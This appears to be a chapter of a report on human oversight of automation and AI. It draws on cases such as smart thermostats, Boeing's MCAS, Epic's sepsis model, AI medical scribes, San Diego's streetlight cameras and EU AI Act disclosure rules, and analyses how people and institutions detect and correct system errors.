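A home can notify people of an action rather than leave them to notice its effects. *The House That Saves Me?* (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 participants, mostly students, in a small experimental house on a university campus in Germany. While each participant sorted coloured cubes, lights and a speaker gave simulated warnings about a nearby gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and a plant with dry soil. For some participants, the house only recommended what to do. For others, it acted after a 30-second countdown that they could stop, or acted at once and let them undo most of its actions.

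Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. But when the automated response to heat was to open the door and all the windows and turn on a fan, several pressed the button to cancel or undo it. In follow-up interviews with 16 people, some explained that open windows could let in more hot air, and one worried about security. They mostly approved of closing everything in response to the gas leak.

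People's feelings of control followed a similar pattern. During the gas leak, participants felt more in control when the house acted immediately than when it gave them a countdown, but during the heat warning they felt more in control with the countdown. A chance to intervene seems to matter most when people doubt the action, and may only add a delay when they agree with it.

Participants had more doubts about the action they could judge for themselves. Anyone can tell whether a room is hot and has some idea of what opening a window will do. But a person who cannot smell gas has to rely on the sensor, and would have little reason to object if it were wrong. Announcing an action therefore lets people know when to check, but may leave them without the information to recognise an error. The experiment did not test this directly, since everyone knew the warnings were simulated, and it measured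 preferences and feelings rather than how many errors people caught.

Eight of the 16 people interviewed preferred a home system that acts unless someone objects, while five wanted it to ask first. One person pointed out that during a fire a resident might already be unconscious and unable to give permission. Others worried they would be too busy to cancel an unwanted action in time.

Unwanted actions can also make people abandon automation that is useful most of the time, as the Arizona owner did with Auto-Away. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023), 324 people tried a simulated smart home online and accepted the automation less when it failed or conflicted with what they were doing. That may be a reasonable response to a faulty system, but the experiment did not measure whether people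 rejected the right things.

### People who cannot use the controls

On a hot day in August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change the temperature on their smart thermostats. They had joined a programme that gave them bill credits for letting the utility adjust their air conditioning when electricity demand was high. Customers could normally override the adjustments, but this time Xcel locked the controls for several hours because of an energy emergency.

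During a lockout, people can notice a problem but can't correct it. In the Oregon summer survey, 58% of people noticed a change and 70% of those people overrode the settings, so about 41% did both. If Nest had locked the thermostats, that share would have been zero, even if everyone had noticed. The customers in Colorado could feel the heat and read the temperature on the wall, so making the system easier to see would not have helped them.

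The thermostats had not made a wrong inference, and Xcel had a reason for overruling its customers. If everyone turns up the air conditioning when the grid is short of electricity, a blackout may leave them all without cooling. But the lockout moved the power to intervene from thousands of users to one institution. That could be right for the grid and still endanger an ill or elderly person whose condition the utility cannot see. Customers had agreed to the programme in advance, but their agreement does not replace the ability to stop the system when it does harm.

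Similar differences in control exist within households. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the Nest in Yang and Newman's study, 18 were men, and the researchers struggled to find women who had initiated the purchase. A professor in Colorado programmed the schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from the rest of his family, who in his view set the temperature needlessly high or low. He may have been right about energy use, but his family's discomfort no longer affected the schedule. The office manager who admitted she would not check the thermostat had lived with it for 18 months and still wanted to learn how to view its schedule.

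Software can create the same inequality without anyone intending it. One man told Zaidi and colleagues that his wife could not change automatic routines he added in the app for his Tapo devices. If a routine turned off the lights while she was reading, she would notice first, but she would have to find a switch or ask him to correct the routine. The switch might turn the lights back on without stopping the routine from running again the next day.

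Discomfort is a much better warning when the person who feels it also has the controls. An owner who adjusts the heating from the office can see in the app that the house is using less energy, but cannot feel that someone at home is cold. Studies that interview only the person who bought the system tend to miss this problem. In 15 of their 19 households, Yang and Newman spoke to only one person, nearly always the man who had installed the thermostat.

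In a shared building, the person affected by an error may not know who could correct it. One person Henkel and colleagues interviewed had lived in a dormitory with automatic shutters, installed to save energy. The shutters moved at six every morning for no apparent reason and woke the resident up.

Many workplaces divide control in the same way, with a facilities manager running the heating and lighting for everyone else. An employee who is too cold can complain, but no employee is personally affected when the lights stay on in an empty meeting room. Finding that kind of waste depends on staff caring enough to look for it and report it, and automation may make them care less. Researchers automated some commonly used electronic devices in ten workplaces for more than a year, taking control of the devices away from staff. Staff became less confident that science and technology could solve environmental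 problems, and less willing to act for the environment themselves. The researchers did not count the faults staff noticed or reported, so it is unclear whether the change in attitude led to less oversight.

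## AI inside infrastructure and professional systems

An employee in a cold office can complain to the facilities manager, but an airline passenger cannot detect a fault in the flight-control software, and a hospital patient may never learn that a program is scoring their risk of a dangerous infection. Pilots, doctors, regulators and city councils have to oversee these systems on behalf of the people affected. They have training, records and legal powers that householders lack, but some have known surprisingly little about the systems they oversee.

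### The software missing from the pilots' manual

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 with a new control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn. It is still relevant to human oversight of AI because the pilots, who were best placed to override it, did not know it was there.

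According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS relied on only one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

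According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require more expensive simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. Indonesia's investigators also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, so the criticism doesn't rest solely on a report by the committee's Democratic staff, which readers might suspect of partisanship.

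The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used to move part of the tail, but they lacked knowledge and time. Business Jet Traveler reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator. An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped the crew find the cause, but it did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

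On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew brought the same plane under control. A newly fitted sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening, and the plane landed safely in Jakarta. But the crew's log entry left out some of the most important symptoms, so the pilots who took off the next morning did not benefit from what the earlier crew had learned. Molloy (2019) explains in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

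Hiding MCAS from pilots helps explain the first crash better than the second, because by the second the FAA knew the system was dangerous and could have grounded the planes. In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about the fault, and the next month an FAA analysis estimated that it could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash, in Ethiopia.

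### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a statistical model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Patients don't see the score. Doctors and nurses get an alert only when the score is high, so a patient whose sepsis the model has missed looks to them like any other patient without an alert.

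Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research, reported the main figures in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Of 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, compared with the 18% it would have caught by flagging the same number of hospitalisations at random.

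Epic had reported much better accuracy, but it used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The original model also counted a patient's antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting what the doctor already suspected.

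An individual doctor was unlikely to discover this. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis without an alert has no particular reason to ask why the software didn't issue one, and treats too few cases to calculate a miss rate. Researchers needed access to thousands of records and an independent definition of sepsis to find the problem. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model's accuracy varied by hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

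Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all four. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84.

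The researchers chose a different alert threshold for each health system, so that the revised model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. But the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. The last column of the table counts those patients as missed.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of analysed cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
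|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, its staff would get fewer false alarms, but the model would miss more cases. Hospitals therefore need to test the model on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals commonly install such tools without this testing. The missing first hour may matter less than it seems, since staff are already examining patients who have just arrived.

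The number of false alarms also depends on what one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the revised model's alerts were right when each hospital stay counted once, but only about 4% when every score counted separately, which is roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The first figure helps a manager decide which patients to put on a watch list, while the second is closer to what a nurse experiences if the software repeats its alerts. A nurse who gets that many false alarms has good reason to stop responding.

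Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals had come to rely on the alerts to care for patients. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study reported a fault in it.

### Notes and messages that doctors sign

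Some hospital AI sends doctors alerts, such as sepsis scores, while other systems write text for them to approve. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor was in the room and has to sign the note, so the scribe's work should be easy to check. The patient usually depends on the doctor to check it.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

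| Error in the draft | Share of the 356 notes | Share with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Made something up | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Showed bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if the doctor had not corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

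The software company supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited notes, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have had a serious error and no edits. The true number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a note unedited if it is correct.

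However, doctors' edits are a poor measure of how carefully they check the notes. About two thirds of the rated notes had no errors, yet doctors edited 85% of the notes for which the company had figures, so many of their edits must have been for style or completeness. A doctor can also rewrite half of a note without noticing a wrong dose, or change very little after reading all of it carefully. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which could reflect differences in vigilance, writing habits or patients.

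The reported error rates are probably too low, because the doctors were rating notes from their own consultations. A doctor who had forgotten that a patient mentioned dizziness would not have noticed that the draft left it out. Most ratings took place within hours of the visit, which helps, but checking the notes against a recording would be better. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking, also points out that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

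Human checking can still remove many errors. The review cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition is an older technology that made many obvious mistakes. An AI scribe that makes a serious error in one note out of 19 gives doctors much less practice in finding errors, and the laboratory research on complacency suggests that they would find a smaller share.

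A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that one scribe, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. Doctors reported that both "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, and there was one mild safety incident. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common inaccuracies, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors using Nabla may have saved time by typing less, checking less or both. The trial did not measure how many mistakes reached the final record.

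Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies. The software made them open a draft for review before they could send it. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, but kept a substantial part of its wording in only 227 replies, about a quarter. When they kept that much, they spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to reply, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so the total time was about the same.

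The extra 19 seconds may have gone to checking the draft, which would be a good sign for oversight and would explain why the software saved no time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues infer that the drafts are safe to use, but they measured how much doctors changed them, not whether the final replies were correct. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a study of 146,000 messages at Dartmouth found that AI drafts often contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that doctors had to catch. Comparing drafts with doctors' own replies can reveal such errors, but not how many of them doctors would have let through. Measuring that requires planted errors, like the dangerous commands in the test of Claude Code.

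### San Diego's streetlights

For years, many people in San Diego walked under streetlights without knowing that the lights contained cameras. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by the local advocacy group PANA, reports that the city agreed to spend $30 million on the technology a decade earlier. The sensors were meant to turn images into data about things like traffic. According to Gizmodo, police could also use the cameras, and more than 30 organisations formed a coalition against what they saw as secretive surveillance.

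In 2020 San Diego's mayor ordered the cameras and sensors on 3,200 streetlights switched off. That November the city council unanimously backed a surveillance ordinance and a volunteer board to review the technology (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*). The ordinance received final approval in August 2022. It required city staff to hold community meetings and write an impact report and a use policy for every surveillance technology, new or old. The board would then review it, the council would vote on it, and the city would review approved technologies every year (Wray, 2022).

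The police soon asked for the cameras back, this time with software that reads number plates. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's draft recommendation, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, advised the council to reject the request because the police had not provided critical information that the ordinance required. The council still approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights in August 2023, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the board lacked epistemic access because it could not get the information it needed, and it lacked causal power because it could only advise.

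The board also had far too much to review. StateScoop reported that the ordinance covered about 300 technologies, that the board had not fully reviewed any of them, and that it would have to review seven or eight a month to meet a September 2026 deadline. Reviewing all 300 every year would mean 25 a month. By July 2026, 24 technologies remained, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026), but this doesn't show that the reviews were careful. A volunteer with 25 impact reports to read may approve them as quickly as a developer approves an agent's commands.

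On 16 November 2026 the San Diego City Council voted 7–0 to end its contract with Flock, which supplies the city's license plate readers. The vote also covered the 500 streetlight cameras, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that a police officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. At an earlier meeting, residents had told the council they feared federal immigration officers would get access to the data, according to the Times of San Diego. When a committee first backed the move, Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* that the mayor could veto it.

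These complaints were all about what people might do with correct number plate readings. In the other cases, the trained operator is supposed to protect the public from the machine's errors, but here the public also needed protection from the operator. A police officer who misuses a camera is unlikely to report it, so this kind of failure calls for an overseer outside the police.

San Diego also had strong powers over its cameras but used them erratically. Officials switched the cameras off in 2020, approved them again in 2023 and voted to remove them in 2026, mostly in response to public pressure or a suspected abuse. Supervision tightened once people knew about the cameras, but the dispute took ten years.

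### Where trained staff are on duty

Pilots know their planes' collision-avoidance system well, though passengers know as little about it as they did about MCAS. The system, called TCAS, is carried by most airliners and tracks the radio signals of nearby planes. If two planes are likely to collide, TCAS warns both crews, then tells one to climb and the other to descend. The instructions are loud and short, and pilots practise following them in simulators. On most planes the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS can't act without their knowledge. Like MCAS, it is conventional software that regulators have certified.

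On 1 July 2002, two planes equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, who could not see that instruction, told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to. The pilots knew about the system, heard its instructions clearly and had time to act, but the rules did not make it clear enough whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

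Aviation is very good at learning from accidents, but it does not always learn quickly. Official investigators traced the cause of the collision, and in 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. But the agency had a warning 17 months before the collision, when a near miss over Japan in January 2001 involved the same conflict between TCAS and a controller. European airliners did not all have to carry improved software until December 2015.

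Power grids are similar. Few people who switch on a light think about the software that helps keep supply and demand in balance, but control-room staff watch it day and night. On 14 August 2003, their monitoring did not prevent a blackout. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2.14 pm, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. Power lines were failing, but without alarms the operators believed the grid was in good order. The company's computer staff restarted a server without checking with the control room that the alarms had come back. Other grid operators telephoned to report trouble, but the FirstEnergy staff did not grasp how serious it was. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

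FirstEnergy's operators were trained, on duty and responsible for the grid, but they were relying on alarm software that had stopped without their knowledge. The official investigation led to mandatory reliability standards, and North American grid operators must now have a separate monitor that alerts them when their alarm software stops.

That remedy suits conventional software better than AI. A monitor can easily detect that a program has stopped, but an AI model can keep running while its output gets worse. The original sepsis model produced scores on schedule at Michigan and still missed two thirds of the cases. Somebody has to keep comparing the output with what actually happened to detect that kind of failure as patients, equipment or power demand change.

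### Can institutions replace users' attention?

The strongest argument for relying on institutions is that they can see patterns no user can. Suppose a benefits system makes a certain error in one decision out of 1,000. Someone who receives 20 decisions in a lifetime has about a 2% chance of ever being affected by it, and would probably think it was a one-off. An auditor who examines 3,000 random decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one example:

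1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An institution can then correct the error for everybody, including people who never knew they were affected. Asking each claimant to study the software would take far more work, achieve less, and be unfair to those too ill or busy to do it.

But the calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise the error in the records. If the auditor can recognise it only one time in ten, they need about 30,000 decisions for the same chance of success. Sometimes only the person affected has the missing information. Patients' reports of pain were evidence of Therac-25 overdoses that the machine's display didn't show, and a patient may be the only person who knows that a medical note has left out a symptom. An institution that doesn't collect or believe such reports loses evidence that it can't replace with more staff.

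Institutions also have conflicts of interest. Boeing wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training, while a passenger wants the plane to be safe whatever it costs Boeing. San Diego's police wanted the cameras they were supposed to justify to the board. If an institution is to oversee a system in place of the people affected, as when a utility locks customers' thermostats, it needs some reason to care about their losses as well as its own.

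TCAS probably has a better record than MCAS because pilots knew about it, practised with it and received its instructions directly. Certification cannot explain the difference, because regulators certified both. Institutions seem to replace passengers' attention successfully when they give someone else the means to monitor the system. However, the two systems do very different jobs. MCAS might have been more dangerous even with a full explanation in the manual, because it acted on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly.

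These cases can't show whether institutions usually succeed, because nobody investigates an ordinary flight as thoroughly as a crash. Known failures are also a biased sample of all failures. Suppose, for illustration, that visible and unseen systems each have 20 serious failures in a year, and that people discover 80% of the failures in visible systems but only 20% of those in unseen ones. The public record will then contain 16 failures of visible systems and four of unseen systems, so the unseen systems will appear four times safer even though the two are equally dangerous.

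The bias can also go the other way. A plane crash gets an official investigation even if its cause was well hidden, while thousands of people may put up with a chatbot's errors without reporting them. Reports about unseen systems therefore contain an unusual number of disasters, along with problems that a university hospital or a campaign group happened to look for. Michigan had researchers who could test the sepsis model, but a small hospital using the same software might never have found out how many cases the model missed.

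Even a careful test can have the same bias. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis required that doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If neither the software nor the doctors detected a patient's sepsis, the patient would therefore count as not having it, and the software's failure to raise an alert would count as a correct result.

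## Design changes and legal duties meant to strengthen oversight

A remedy has to address the step of oversight that fails. Telling doctors to watch sepsis software more closely won't prevent missed cases, because the software shows them nothing when it misses one. A sign can help someone who has never heard of a system, but not an operator who knows it well and has stopped checking it. Many tests of remedies have measured whether people liked a design or saved energy with it, which is weaker evidence of better oversight than a count of the errors they caught.

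### Telling people that a system is there

The simplest remedy is a label where people use the AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend putting it close to where the person types or speaks. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which doesn't tell people which answers came from AI. The Commission also warns that people stop noticing banners they see all the time.

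The Commission consulted companies, governments and others before issuing this advice. A consultation can show which labels people prefer, but not whether labels help users catch more of a chatbot's mistakes. According to Freire and colleagues, people who know they are talking to software may still respond as though it had a human-like mind, which is a reason to doubt that labels help. The Facebook users who started adjusting their feeds had received much more help than a label provides.

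A sign beside a camera or sensor can reach people who never chose to use the system. To support oversight, it would have to show who runs the device, what it records and where to complain. Residents of San Diego could have learned about the cameras on the city's streetlights years earlier from signs, but signs would not have revealed that a police officer may have misused the cameras.

A public register lists the systems an organisation uses, including those with no screen or physical location where a notice could be posted. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, reduced the information companies must enter for systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Companies must still register these systems, so people can learn that a system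 exists but may find out less about it.

The number of visitors is a poor measure of a register's value. If software affects 100,000 people and one in 10,000 opens the register, it has ten readers. Ten could be enough if one is a journalist who then tests the software, but useless if they all read the description and move on. A better measure would be how many complaints, audits and corrections began with an entry. Until a city counts those, its register is evidence of openness but not of better error detection.

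### Handing work back to people

There is better evidence for temporarily returning an automated task to people, because researchers counted the failures that people detected. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants supervised the automated engine monitor for three half-hour sessions while doing other tasks manually. Participants detected few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly did so, and a comparison group left the task to the software throughout.

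Both groups that took back the task detected significantly more failures once the software was running it again. Taking back the task seems to have kept people alert, much like using software whose reliability varies, but without making the software worse. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it did not test whether the improvement would last for a working day.

Researchers have also tried to find the best time for a handover. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 20 students and used it to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Another 20 students got the same schedule of switches regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well, including at detecting failures in a separate automated task.

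Both groups had the same number of switches, so this result is not evidence against handing work back. It suggests only that timing the switches by brain activity added little, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment had about a one in three chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. In a second experiment, students who turned the automation on themselves with a button reported a higher workload and managed their resources worse than students who had no control over it. A fixed schedule may therefore be better than leaving the decision to a busy operator.

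A hospital could apply the idea by having doctors write one in every nine notes themselves, matching the share of time that people in the 1996 experiment spent on the engine task. Doctors would keep in practice and might read the AI's drafts more critically, though nobody knows whether an effect seen in people watching gauges carries over to reading text. The idea suits homes less well because few people would agree to run their heating by hand one week in nine.

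### What false alarms cost

Alerts spare people from checking everything, but their usefulness depends on how common errors are. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A second program alerts an official to 90% of the wrong decisions, but also to 5% of the right ones. It raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. The chance that a decision is wrong, given an alert, is therefore:

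(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The table also shows what happens if the decisions become more accurate, or if the office makes the alerts stricter so that they flag 60% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of right ones. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Alerts a month | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of decisions wrong, original alerts | 585 | 90 | 15% |
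| 0.1% of decisions wrong, original alerts | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% of decisions wrong, stricter alerts | 110 | 60 | 55% |

Making the decisions ten times more accurate barely reduces the number of alerts, because correct decisions trigger nearly all of them. The official now has to read more than 50 alerts to find one error. Nurses face the same problem with repeated sepsis alerts.

The stricter alerts flag fewer errors but may lead the official to correct more. At ten minutes each, the 585 original alerts take almost 98 hours a month. If that workload leads the official to read only 30% of them properly, the official will correct 27 errors. The stricter alerts take about 18 hours, and an official who reads 90% of them properly will correct 54 errors. The original alerts would do better only if the official read more than 60% of them properly.

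A test of alerts therefore has to count the errors that people correct. A company that reported only the share of errors its program flagged would recommend the original alerts, which flagged 90%, even if the stricter ones led to twice as many corrections.

The official will also never hear about the 40 errors that the stricter alerts miss. Checking a random 200 of the decisions without alerts each month would find about one of them. That is far too few to correct the problem, but over a year it would let the office roughly estimate how many errors the alerts miss.

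### Helping households understand and correct automation

Yang and Newman drew three proposals from their interviews with Nest owners. One, which they call exception flagging, lets a person mark an unusual action so that the system does not learn from it. The Californian who turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter could have marked that change as temporary. This feature would be easy to program, but people do not always know at the time that an action is exceptional, and it is unclear when the system should ask them about it afterward.

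Another proposal, incidental intelligibility, is to explain the system as part of something the person is already doing. Yang and Newman observed that people rarely want to study how a thermostat learns and become curious mainly when something goes wrong. A thermostat could display "saved for every Tuesday at 6 pm" when someone turns the dial, so that the owner would learn how it works when a mistake is easiest to undo.

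Their remaining proposal, constrained engagement, is to limit how much attention each device requires, since a home may eventually have dozens or even hundreds of them. They thought the Nest mostly achieved this, although its owners' attention later faded. They did not test whether any of the three proposals helps people find errors.

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, by Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, describes a field trial of ThermoCoach, a system that looked for waste for the household but left the decision to them. ThermoCoach used sensors to work out when a home was usually empty, then emailed the household its current schedule and three more economical ones, with the predicted savings and effect on comfort. People could edit a schedule or switch to it with one click.

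Over 12 weeks, homes with ThermoCoach saved 4.7% more energy than homes that programmed a Nest by hand, and 12.4% more than homes that used the Nest's automatic features. Eight of the 13 homes that received emailed suggestions adopted a new schedule. Six of those eight had previously had no energy-saving periods, so the emails alerted residents to waste they could not feel.

However, ThermoCoach itself found the waste, and the trial did not measure whether people would have noticed a bad suggestion. One participant liked it because "somebody was thinking for me". Participants found suggestions more credible when the suggestions matched the household's routine, but a schedule can match the routine and still fail to account for a pet or a sleeping baby. A further trial could include a few unsuitable schedules and count how many people reject them.

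*Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020) examined what information people want from a smart home. Twenty people aged 20 to 33 acted out scenes in a laboratory in Taiwan furnished as a living room. A hidden researcher turned appliances on, sometimes the wrong ones, and messages gave the supposed system's confidence, such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC".

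Participants generally disliked silent actions. Most wanted the home to ask permission when its confidence was low and to go ahead when it was high. They also wanted it to ask before doing anything risky, such as turning on the gas. Some saw no value in a confidence figure once it was too late to stop the action.

These preferences would leave a gap in oversight, because a system that asks only when it is unsure will make its most confident mistakes without asking. Those mistakes angered participants most. Participants also excused many wrong actions that seemed reasonable. One wanted the air conditioning but accepted the television coming on because it might have been the next thing to turn on. Others planned to adapt to the system, for example by staring at a light longer so the camera would pick up what they wanted.

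The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so actions with high figures were no more likely to be right. The experiment therefore could not test whether accurate confidence figures help people catch errors. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, which matched a language model's wording to its confidence, is better evidence on that point.

A design can also show limits other than the system's confidence. A thermostat's app, for example, could include a floor plan of the rooms its motion sensor covers. That might have spared the Arizona owner from walking past the sensor every hour to find out something similar.

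### Which human-like features to keep

Designers could remove faces, names and small talk that serve no purpose, because people who judge a machine as if it were a person may look for the wrong mistakes. The case for removing a feature is strongest when it has a known drawback, as with the industrial robot whose human-like design drew people's eyes away from its work. Changing a chatbot's name and emoji may achieve little if training has also made it warmer and less accurate.

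But some human-like features are useful. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023) compared arrows, pictures of human eyes and two simplified designs of robot eyes on a computer screen. Each of the 39 participants saw one type. The eyes or arrows pointed to one of eight places in a picture of a room. A letter then appeared there in about four out of five trials and elsewhere in the rest. People looked towards the letter and identified it soonest with the simplified robot eyes.

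The researchers think people follow eyes automatically but have to interpret an arrow. Simplified eyes worked better than realistic ones, so a robot does not need to look very human to benefit. But pandemic restrictions halved the planned sample, leaving only about ten people for each type, and no participant worked beside a real robot.

People also find it hard to suppress an automatic response to eyes that point the wrong way. In the later experiments with the robot Sawyer, people responded faster with eyes, but they were not clearly better at noticing wrong cues than they were with arrows. Eyes could still help if a robot is about to pick up the wrong part and looks at that part first, because a worker then has slightly longer to stop it. This works only if the same motion plan controls both the eyes and the arm.

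### What the EU requires people to be told

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets interaction as a direct, two-way exchange, so the rule covers chatbots, voice assistants, humanoid robots, robots that work alongside people, and coding agents. An AI agent that makes a booking or negotiates a purchase must also disclose whom it is acting for, which helps people work out who should be held responsible for the result.

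The Commission's examples of systems outside the rule include spam filters, recommendation software, assembly robots in closed factories, software that predicts when machines need maintenance, and decision-support software whose output people can see but not respond to. The duty to disclose thus applies mainly to systems that people can already see or talk to, and it doesn't cover spam filters, which Americans recognised as AI least often in the Pew test.

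Drawing the line there makes sense because a chatbot, unlike a spam filter, can pass for a person. Requiring a notice for every piece of background software would also cause the banner blindness that the Commission warns about. But the rule addresses deception more than ignorance, so it does little for people who don't know that a system exists.

Other duties fill part of the gap. Under Article 50, organisations must tell people when they are exposed to software that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits, with an exception for some law enforcement. A camera that only counts cars does neither, so this rule would not require a sign. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This could be the most useful notice in the Act for someone claiming benefits, but the EU has postponed the part that contains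 it.
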